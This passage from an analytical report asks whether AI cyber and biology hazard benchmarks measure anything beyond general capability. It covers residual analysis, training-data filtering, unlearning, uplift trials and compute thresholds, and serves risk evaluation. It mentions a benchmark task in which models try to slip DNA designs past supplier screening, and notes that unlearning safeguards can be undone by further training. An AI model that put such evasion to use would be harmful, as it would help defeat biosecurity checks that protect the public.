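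In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but AISI had estimated 8 months in November 2025, so a few new releases could change the result considerably.

AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general, using METR's data. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. Cyber skill therefore seems to have grown at about the same pace as programming and general capability up to early 2026.

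The by-product view predicts equal rates, but equal rates would also occur if developers worked equally hard on both skills. They do count against the idea that cyber skill had been improving faster than general capability for years.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded AISI's cyber trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. A single new model can't move a long trend very far, so this small change is weak evidence that the jump was larger in cyber than in software.

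The cyber estimate for these two models is also very imprecise, because the test was nearly too easy for them. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. The suite can show that the two models are above trend, but it can't measure how far above or reliably rank them.

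### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models provide another comparison because their developers have different data and priorities from the developers of the leading closed models. If cyber skill follows general capability, open-weight models should trail closed ones by about the same number of months on cyber tests as on general tests. A longer lag on cyber would suggest that closed developers have put extra work into it, or that open developers left out security material. A shorter lag would suggest that open developers had concentrated on cyber or on related skills such as coding.

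AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures general capability, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026. These figures appear consistent, although they cover different models, and Epoch AI's average gap of eight ECI points would take nearly seven months to close at the current trend.

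It is more informative to compare the lags of the same models. For the two that AISI tested, the last column of this table gives the time since a closed model first reached the same general ECI, calculated from Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Cyber lag, individual tasks | Cyber lag, simulated networks | General lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 5 months | more than 7 months | 8.5 months |
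| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months | just under 7 months | 7 months |

Both models trail by about three months less on individual tasks than on the general index. Most of that difference disappears on simulated networks, which require long sequences of actions. Open-weight developers may have made especially good progress on coding and short security tasks without catching up in long autonomous work. AISI notes that its results can't show whether a model stops making progress on a network because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't follow a long plan.

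The comparison here also depends on the measure of general capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that, on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. By that index, GLM-5.2 lags about as much on individual cyber tasks as it does in general capability, and it looks weak on simulated networks.

Open-weight models' general lag could also be longer than these indices suggest, because training to the test may raise their scores on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private ones but by only 4 to 6 months on public ones. If public benchmarks do overstate these models' general capability, their cyber lag, which AISI measured with its own tasks, is unusually short.

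The two lags have also moved in opposite directions. AISI's cyber lag was between 6 and 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and it shrank for later models. According to Epoch AI, the general lag widened slightly after October 2025, from an average of three months to four. If general capability alone determined cyber scores, the two lags should move together. But the change in the general lag is small, and AISI's latest range comes from just two models, so this is at most a hint of a separate cyber trend.

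AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a good test case, and AISI planned to test it once the weights were public. Kimi K3's general ECI is 157.3, between GPT-5.4's 156.5 and GPT-5.5's 158.7. Interpolating on the logit scale between those two models' scores on AISI's expert tasks gives a predicted score of about 60% for Kimi K3 under the same conditions. A score near 60% would support the by-product view, while a score near 40% would suggest that the closed models' jump depended on something other than general capability.

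## Evidence from biology and chemistry tests

Biology has more kinds of hazard test than cybersecurity, but fewer published comparisons with general capability. The tests range from quizzes on published facts to tasks in which a model writes and runs software. The evidence supports the reasonable guess that quizzes add the least to what general tests measure. The evidence is thin on whether tests of research skill, laboratory troubleshooting and independent work add progressively more, as one might also guess, and some of it suggests they don't.

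### Textbook knowledge: WMDP

The biology questions in WMDP have four answer options each and cover six topics, including virology, the history of bioweapons and the viral vectors used in gene research. The questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy, on the theory that a model that can answer them probably also knows related facts that would be dangerous to publish. Scores are usually compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, not with an expert's score.

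*Deep Ignorance* reports that the simple trick of always choosing the longest option scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting their scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the answer options. If so, the higher scores reflect neither dangerous knowledge nor general capability.

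Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, WMDP scores had a correlation of 0.886 with general capability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) found almost the same figure using a different method. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, analyzed 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using a form of item response theory that allows for several abilities. The researchers did not specify in advance what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis identified two main abilities, which they call general reasoning and safety. The table compares WMDP, with its sign reversed so that more correct answers mean a higher score, with the six benchmarks meant to measure general reasoning.

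| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 |
| BBH | 0.94 |
| WMDP | 0.89 |
| GPQA | 0.81 |
| IFEval | 0.72 |
| MATH | 0.70 |
| MuSR | 0.67 |

WMDP correlates more strongly with general reasoning ability than do four of the six benchmarks meant to measure that ability. The 95% interval for its correlation would run from 0.84 to 0.92 if the models were independent. The correlation is probably a little too high, because WMDP's questions helped define the measure of general reasoning. All 100 models were released by March 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

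There is little evidence for chemistry beyond the WMDP quiz. Scores on its chemistry part correlated at 0.81 with general capability among the chat models Ren and colleagues tested, and Ai2 did not report chemistry scores separately. No public chemistry test of troubleshooting or agentic work seems to have scores for many models. Biology results are a poor substitute because a developer could have trained a model heavily on one subject and not the other.

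### Research skills: LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark from the research organization FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful assistant to a biologist. AI developers use parts of it in their biorisk evaluations, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes. These parts include ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures), SeqQA (biological sequences), Cloning Scenarios (planning work with DNA) and FigQA (interpreting figures from papers).

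These parts require different general skills. FigQA depends on vision, while SeqQA involves exact operations on long strings of letters, which are easier for a model that can write code. If an evaluator predicted all the scores from one general number, some of the residuals would reflect those skills rather than knowledge of biology. For example, several Claude models do worse on an image test than the ECI predicts, so they might get negative residuals on FigQA even if they knew as much biology as competing models. A sensible control would be questions in the same format about figures from economics or engineering.

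Nobody appears to have published a correlation between LAB-Bench and a general capability measure. *LifeSciBench*, a newer test of biology research tasks, gives a hint about whether research skill can vary separately from general capability. It compared five models on about 750 tasks, which graders scored with rubrics written by experts. GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized for the life sciences, did best and passed 36.1% of the tasks. It could have led because training on biology raises biology scores in particular, or because it was built on a stronger general model. Only a comparison with its general scores could rule out the second explanation.

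### Laboratory troubleshooting: the VCT

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own areas of expertise.

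The VCT should arguably be more distinct from general tests, because much of what makes an experiment succeed is not in textbooks. Researchers learn it from colleagues in lab meetings and hallway conversations. General benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, competition problems and programming tasks, so a model could do well on them without this knowledge. If only unusual training data could supply it, models with the same general capability should differ a lot on the VCT. SecureBio has been building more tests of such practical knowledge, and Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe the goal in *2025 in Review* as moving beyond "does the model know biology".

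The best counterargument comes from SecureBio's own explanation of its results. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions both had answered. SecureBio points out that each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and thinks that models have absorbed this consensus from fragments scattered across papers, online forums and patents. If the knowledge was already written down in this way, the models that had learned most from their training data and could best connect the pieces would do best on the VCT, and probably on general tests too.

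Published scores show a steady rise:

| Model | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (pre-release version) | later in 2026 | about 61% |

The scores follow the order of release exactly. That is consistent with a gain in general capability, but almost any test would rank these models in the same order.

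Comparing models from the same period is more informative. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 got the highest VCT score SecureBio had recorded. It also had a higher general ECI (158.7) than GPT-5.4 (156.5) or Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0).

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a possible exception. It was the first model to outscore every virologist who took the test, and no OpenAI model did so until GPT-5.5. Better vision could be part of the reason, since more than two-thirds of the questions include an image. An evaluator could check this using the scores SecureBio also reports for the text-only questions. If a model's lead disappears on those questions, good vision explains the lead better than knowledge of virology does.

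If general capability determined every biology score, GPT-5.5 should also have led on SecureBio's other quizzes. It did not, although refusals make the comparison difficult:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Models that scored higher on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
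| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%), GPT-5.2 (56.2%), each refusing about 16% |

On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.2's three-point lead over GPT-5.5 is easy to explain away, because it would disappear if GPT-5.2 would have got only about 37% of its refused questions right. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead is harder to explain away, because the model would have had to get nearly all of its refused questions wrong to fall level with GPT-5.5. However, its score has a margin of error of 3.8 points, and the test has only 96 questions.

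On these few scores, World-Class Biology differs more from the general ranking than the VCT does, although the argument about unwritten knowledge implies the opposite.

Small differences in VCT scores are also uncertain. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but that margin comes from repeated runs on the same questions. Across different sets of 322 similar questions, the standard error would be about 2.8 points. Testing two models on the same questions reduces the error in the difference between their scores, but the three-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is still weak evidence of a difference in virology skill.

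The test itself has also changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only part. The 2025 version had 101 text-only questions. VCT scores from different reports may not be comparable unless they come from the same version and subset.

### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio's public dashboard of results would be the best starting point for a proper residual analysis. SecureBio says the dashboard covers more than three years, nine model companies and over a dozen evaluation metrics. SecureBio runs each evaluation with identical settings for every model, so differences in tools or token budgets are less likely to produce false residuals. The dashboard also combines scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI.

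An evaluator could predict the Bio Capabilities Index from the general ECI for every model that has both, then examine the residuals. Nobody appears to have published them.

Subtracting the general index from a biology index could mislead. Unlike the Cyber-ECI, which shares a scale with the general index, an index fitted only to biology tests has its own zero point and unit. A model that scores 155 on the biology index and 150 on the general index has therefore not necessarily done better in biology. Regression and rank comparisons both avoid this problem.

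For now, two models' scores give a rough estimate of how fast VCT scores rise with general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI score of 130 and a VCT score of 33.6%, while GPT-5.5 has an ECI score of 158.7 and a VCT score of 52.0%. On the logit scale, VCT scores therefore rise by about 0.027 per ECI point. At the current pace of 14 ECI points a year, a year of general progress would add about 9 percentage points to a VCT score near 50%. On the same scale, ExploitBench scores rise about 12 times as fast per ECI point, based on the line fitted to Anthropic's four models.

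Suppose two models have the same general ECI, but one scores 50% on a hazard test and the other 60%. On ExploitBench, an ECI error of 1.3 points would explain the gap, and the ECI's errors are often larger than that. On the VCT, the error would have to be about 15 points, so the gap would be much better evidence that the models differ in something besides general capability.

The VCT slope is rough because it comes from only two models, and the ECI of 130 may be for an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the one SecureBio tested. Errors in the answer key may also have flattened the slope. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and if an official answer is wrong, a better model can't gain points by answering correctly.

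The line predicts a general ECI of roughly 172 for GPT-6.2 Astra, given its VCT score of about 61%. If its actual ECI were far lower, that would be a reason to look for a gain specific to virology.

In a RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to analyze individual tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks instead of whole tests. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

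Larger gains on risk-relevant tasks could come from a general gain in capability, rather than a hazard-specific one, if those tasks are also the harder ones. For example, if an AI model's ability rises from 2 to 3 on the scale of a simple item response model, its chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 0 rises from 88% to 95%, while its chance on a task with a difficulty of 2.5 rises from 38% to 62%. The gain on the harder task is more than three times as large, even though only one ability has changed. To find a hazard-specific gain, an evaluator would have to compare risk-relevant tasks with harmless tasks that were equally hard for earlier models.

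### Agentic tasks: ABC-Bench

The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) requires models to carry out work on a computer, using tools such as Python and, for some tasks, web search. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, describe its three tasks:

- **Fragment Design:** the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a given longer sequence.
- **Screening Evasion:** the model tries to get a DNA design past the checks that suppliers use to spot dangerous orders.
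- **Liquid Handling Robot:** the model writes a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure.

For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology lab experience and at least two years of Python experience. The biologists had up to five hours per task, and results from 9 to 13 of them counted for each task.

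The table gives average scores over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit. The averages exclude refused attempts, and an asterisk means that the model refused at least half of its attempts.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | refused all | 1.00 |
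| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

These scores depend heavily on programming, a general skill. Liu and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of the benchmark's coverage, because models can largely complete all three tasks by writing code. They add that biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, not by writing a Python script. Several experts made coding errors, even though the researchers corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring.

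SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outperformed the human experts most consistently at coding. It suggests that Screening Evasion may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity, because that task requires more biological creativity and the experts were most competitive on it. Consistent with this, the four models with results on all three tasks beat the experts' average by 0.52 on Fragment Design and 0.50 on the robot task, but by only 0.33 on Screening Evasion.

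Checking one's own work is another general skill that affects the scores. Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high writing the programs. An assistant sent the model any error messages, and it usually fixed the problem at once. All three experiments produced the correct DNA. The model had succeeded less often in simulation, and the researchers suspect this was because it did not always test its programs thoroughly, although it had the software to do so. A model trained to test its code more carefully would probably score higher on this hazard test without learning any biology.

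For ABC-Bench, the general measure should therefore include ordinary software engineering tests and long tasks that use tools. It would also help to rerun the design tasks with a ready-made design program, so that the model makes the biological decisions but writes little code. If the ranking of the models changed a lot, that would mean the original scores depended largely on coding.

Each of the three tasks should also have its own residual. Across the eight models, Fragment Design and the robot task have a rank correlation of about −0.35. This could easily be chance, given the small number of models, the many refusals and the scores at the ceiling, but it doesn't support the idea that ABC-Bench measures a single ability. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 are also inconclusive. The model matched or beat GPT-5.4 on every task but set no records.

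### Lowering hazard scores on purpose

All the evidence described so far comes from comparing models as their developers released them. Researchers have also modified models to test whether they could lower a hazard score without changing general scores.

An early example is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced an unlearning method in the same 2024 paper that introduced WMDP. It retrains a model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activity inside the network, while ordinary text produces much the same activity as before. In Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, the method lowered the biology score from about 64% to 31%, not far above chance, but lowered the MMLU score only from about 58% to 57%.

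However, unlearning may hide knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* notes that others have undone existing safeguards of this kind with a few hundred or fewer steps of further training. Its researchers therefore tried to prevent the model from learning the material at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. One model got unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered one, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biothreat-related words, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

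The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so they compared the models on stricter versions of the test. In one version, the models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance.

The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of general capability on a version of MMLU that left out four biology and medical subjects, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Their hazard scores also stayed low after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, so the filtering had probably kept the knowledge out and not just hidden it.

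These experiments show that an intervention can separate hazardous knowledge from general capability, but not that the two vary separately among ordinary models. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, yet a surgeon can lengthen one leg without changing the other. Similarly, WMDP scores can correlate at 0.89 with general reasoning across 100 released models, even though a developer who filtered the training data could produce a model that scores far lower on WMDP than its general reasoning would predict.

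The results count against the view that WMDP and general tests measure exactly the same ability, because filtering lowered the WMDP score without lowering the general scores. They also show that WMDP can detect a hazard-specific difference between models. An evaluator could check other tests by giving them to a filtered model and an unfiltered version of the same model. If both models scored the same on a biology hazard test, the test would either be measuring something else or be too hard for both of them. The VCT may be too hard for this check, since models this small would probably do badly on it with or without filtering.

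Filtering might also have less effect on agentic tests. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write more questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, then gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well, so they lacked facts but could still read and use the ones they were given. A model with web search might find much of the missing information during an agentic task.

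Some leading developers have said they filter hazardous material from their training data, but *Deep Ignorance* found that none had given precise details. Before treating a low biology residual as a sign of generally weak biology skills, an evaluator should find out what the developer removed and test the model on ordinary biology.

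## Deciding whether a high correlation makes a hazard test useless

A residual score is the part of a hazard score that general capability doesn't account for. But if general capability is what makes models dangerous, the residual leaves out most of the danger. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems could do more harm if used maliciously. If cyber skill is a by-product of general capability, every residual could stay near zero while models became steadily better at breaking into computers.

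### Two models, one with no residual

Take the line fitted to six models in the earlier example, which predicts a hazard score from the ECI, and add two more models:

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 146 | 130 |
| Predicted hazard score | 79% | 10% |
| Actual hazard score | 79% | 30% |
| Residual in logits | 0 | +1.34 |

If the test measures a skill that attackers need, Model J is riskier today than Model K, even though K ranks first by residuals. J solves more than twice as many of the tasks, so an attacker who could use either model would choose J.

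K's residual is still worth investigating because it may carry over to K's successors. If it did, and the developer used the same training methods on a model with J's general capability, the new model would score about 93%. K could also cause more harm than J if anyone could download K while J stayed behind working safeguards, but neither the hazard score nor the residual measures access.

### Over-control

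Statisticians call it over-control when an adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. In hazard tests, general capability probably raises a dangerous skill, which then makes harm possible. Someone who removes general capability from the hazard score and treats the rest as the risk leaves out the part of the dangerous skill that comes from general capability, even though that part also makes harm possible.

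River levels have the same problem. An engineer looking for a blocked channel might look for places where the water is higher than expected from recent rainfall. But officials deciding whether to evacuate a town need the actual level, because the water can flood houses even if rain explains all of it.

Removing the part of a hazard test's scores that general capability predicts can make them much worse for ranking models by danger. Suppose harm depends entirely on the skill that the test measures, the test has no error, and its scores correlate with general capability at 0.87. The residual scores would then correlate with harm at only 0.49, while the general capability score alone would correlate with harm at 0.87.

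Regression can mislead in a related way. If an evaluator in this example predicted harm from both scores, the hazard score would get all the weight and the general score would get none. General capability would still contribute to harm, but only by improving the skill the hazard test measures.

An evaluator does have to subtract general capability when asking whether security training raised a model's cyber score, because general capability could also explain the increase. Zhu warns that adjusting for release date can also be over-control, because the trend it removes includes real progress.

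### The case for a general threshold

If hazard scores follow general capability so closely, a regulator could skip the hazard tests and require safeguards for any model above a certain level of general capability or training compute. The EU's AI Act does something like this. It regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has stricter duties.

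The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, is below the threshold, but doubling its training tokens would put it above. The classification matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

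A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which leaves time to prepare safeguards. The model can't lower that figure by refusing questions, and nobody has to write or guard a set of dangerous questions. The threshold also covers hazards for which no test exists yet. Compute is a rough guide to hazard, since it predicted WMDP's biology scores well among Ren and colleagues' chat models.

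The threshold's main weakness is its age. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the threshold dates from 2023, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The threshold also misses some capable models, because the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold fall each year. At that rate, a developer could after three years match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 5 × 10²². Even a much slower fall would let some capable models stay under the threshold.

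A threshold on a general index such as the ECI would avoid this problem because it measures capability directly, but it would still miss some models with high hazard scores. Suppose a regulator is worried about the top fifth of models on a hazard test, the test correlates with the index at 0.87, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If the regulator flagged the top fifth of models on the index, it would miss about 29% of the worrying ones. Flagging the top 40% would reduce that to about 5%, but it would also put safeguards on many models that don't need them.

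A general threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models need safeguards by default, but using one to exempt a model from testing is risky. The AI Act can also cover models below its threshold. Article 51 includes models shown to have high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and other indicators, and the Commission can also decide to classify a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel.

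### What a general index cannot do

Hazard tests are still necessary for at least three jobs, even if they correlate very strongly with general capability.

One use of a hazard test is to show how skilled a model is. An ECI of 158 has no obvious meaning to a biosecurity official, but a VCT score of 52% is easier to interpret because virologists averaged 22.1% in their own fields. An evaluator could convert the ECI into a predicted hazard score, but the prediction may be too imprecise to support a decision. In the six-model example, the 95% prediction interval for one model ran from 54% to 89%.

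However, comparing models with experts has become less useful for ruling out danger. According to a METR (2026) post on lessons from a large biology trial, written by one of the people who ran it, developers could once cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model was not yet dangerous, but models now beat experts on most of these tests. One result, described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A test that can no longer rule out danger can still show that a model has passed a certain level of skill.

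Another purpose of hazard tests is to identify specialized models. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems fail at some tasks that look easier than ones they can do. A general index averages over these strengths and weaknesses, so a model trained heavily on virology could have a modest score. Training it might also take too little compute to exceed a legal threshold.

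Hazard tests can also check safeguards. If an update accidentally switches off a filter on biology questions, the model's general capability doesn't change, but its score on a hazard test run with the safeguards on will rise suddenly. When testing safeguards, the evaluator should count refusals as successes for the safeguard instead of leaving them out, because refusals are the behavior being measured.

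### Matching the use to the requirement

Whether a hazard test needs discriminant validity depends on what the evaluator wants to do with the score:

| Use | What the test needs | Is discriminant validity necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking absolute risk | Realistic tasks, room above the best current score, strong tools and prompts | No |
| Attributing a rise to hazard-specific training | A reliable residual score and a broad general measure | Yes |
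| Ranking models | Small errors compared with the gaps between models | Only for telling apart models of similar general capability |
| Judging a mitigation | A score that falls when the dangerous skill or access to it falls | Not across released models, but general tests must show whether the model has also become weaker overall |

A correlation of 0.95 with general capability does not make a hazard test worse at measuring absolute risk. If the skill is dangerous and the score measures it well, whether the model needs safeguards does not depend on why its score rose. The test does have to be hard enough to keep measuring the skill as models improve. AISI's suite of cyber tasks was no longer hard enough once Mythos Preview solved its longest tasks on every attempt.

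A high correlation is most damaging when an evaluator wants to attribute a rise in hazard scores to a developer's security training. The evaluator has to rule out a general gain, which isn't possible with a test that reproduces general scores. The evaluator also has to check that the residual, the part of the hazard score that general scores don't predict, isn't due to refusals, format or other causes that could imitate a hazard-specific skill.

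Ranking models by danger falls between these cases. A hazard test that only reproduced the general capability ranking could still order models sensibly, but the evaluator could have got the same order from public scores. The test is worth running when two models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, have nearly equal general capability and the evaluator needs to know which is better at attacks.

Judging a mitigation requires comparing the same model before and after the change, so the correlation across released models is largely irrelevant. Filtering the training data passed this check, because WMDP scores fell while general scores held up. If general scores had fallen too, the researchers might just have made the model weaker overall.

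### Incremental validity

So far the argument has assumed that hazard scores say something about harm. Incremental validity is a way to test that assumption. The psychologist Lee Sechrest proposed in 1963 that a new test should improve the prediction of some outcome beyond what existing measures already achieve. For hazard tests, the evaluator fits two nested regressions, meaning that the second contains everything in the first plus one more variable:

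1. outcome = *a* + *b* × general score
2. outcome = *a* + *b* × general score + *c* × hazard score

The outcome should be something other than a benchmark, such as how many novices complete a laboratory task with each model's help. Incremental validity is the rise in variance explained from the first regression to the second. It depends on three correlations:

rise in variance explained = (*h* − *g* × *r*)² / (1 − *r*²)

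Here *h* is the correlation between the hazard score and the outcome, *g* is the correlation between the general score and the outcome, and *r* is the correlation between the two scores. Suppose *g* is 0.60 and *r* is 0.87. The general score alone then explains 36% of the variance in the outcome.

| Correlation between hazard score and outcome | Variance explained by both scores | Rise |
|---|---|---|
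| 0.52 | 36% | 0 points |
| 0.60 | 38% | 2 points |
| 0.65 | 43% | 7 points |
| 0.70 | 49% | 13 points |

A hazard test can therefore correlate at 0.52 with real harm and still add nothing to a general index. But a test that predicts the outcome only slightly better than the index does can usefully add to it, even though the two correlate at 0.87.

An evaluator would need about 70 independent models, each with its own measured outcome, to have an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point rise. Errors in the general score can also create a false rise, just as they can create a false partial correlation.

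### Laboratory trials

Uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with AI models than without them, come closest to providing a suitable outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

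Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI giving no help or a good deal of help.

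The trial can't show whether any hazard score predicts how much a model helps participants better than general capability does. Participants could switch freely between any models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the trial only has a result for the group as a whole. Newer models also became available partway through, including GPT-5 on day 28. Even with a separate result for each model, the hazard scores might have been too similar to reveal a relationship, because Hong and colleagues had chosen the models based on their scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and cloning tests.

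The cloning part of the trial gives a hint about how well hazard scores translate into help. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzed the records in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

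The models scored well on cloning tests but often gave bad advice about cloning, probably partly because of how people asked. Experts write precise benchmark questions, while novices may leave out essential details, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on poor prompts than 2026 models do. Evaluators who want a hazard score with incremental validity might therefore do better to write questions the way novices do.

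The trial's outcome also depends on how much of the difficulty lies in manual skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing task partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group succeeded without AI help. If manual skill is a weak barrier, better advice from newer models could raise success rates considerably.

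### Trials on computer tasks

Results from computer-based tasks look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, some for up to 13 hours. Access to AI models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4.2 (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it.

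These outcomes are too similar to the hazard tests to validate them. If a model scores well on the VCT, a novice who copies its answers will too, even if the VCT is unrelated to laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues also gave participants several models at once, so this trial again has no outcomes for individual models.

A model's own score did not reliably predict how well people did with it, even on the same test. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On HLE, novices with AI scored 27.8%, higher than the best model's 21.1% alone. Such differences could depend on how people use a model as much as on its knowledge.

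Some company trials cover one model at a time. Zhang and colleagues mention Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, but note that earlier uplift studies had only about 8 to 10 participants. With groups that small, the error in each model's outcome would be larger than most differences between models.

Trials in cybersecurity are at an earlier stage. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity? (2026)* followed a novice through capture-the-flag challenges with AI help. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions (2026)* studied people working with AI in a live 24-hour contest and ran autonomous agents on the same new challenges. The second study's design could test incremental validity if each participant were limited to one of many models, because each model would then have both a score for working alone and a measure of how much it helped people.

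### A trial that could answer the question

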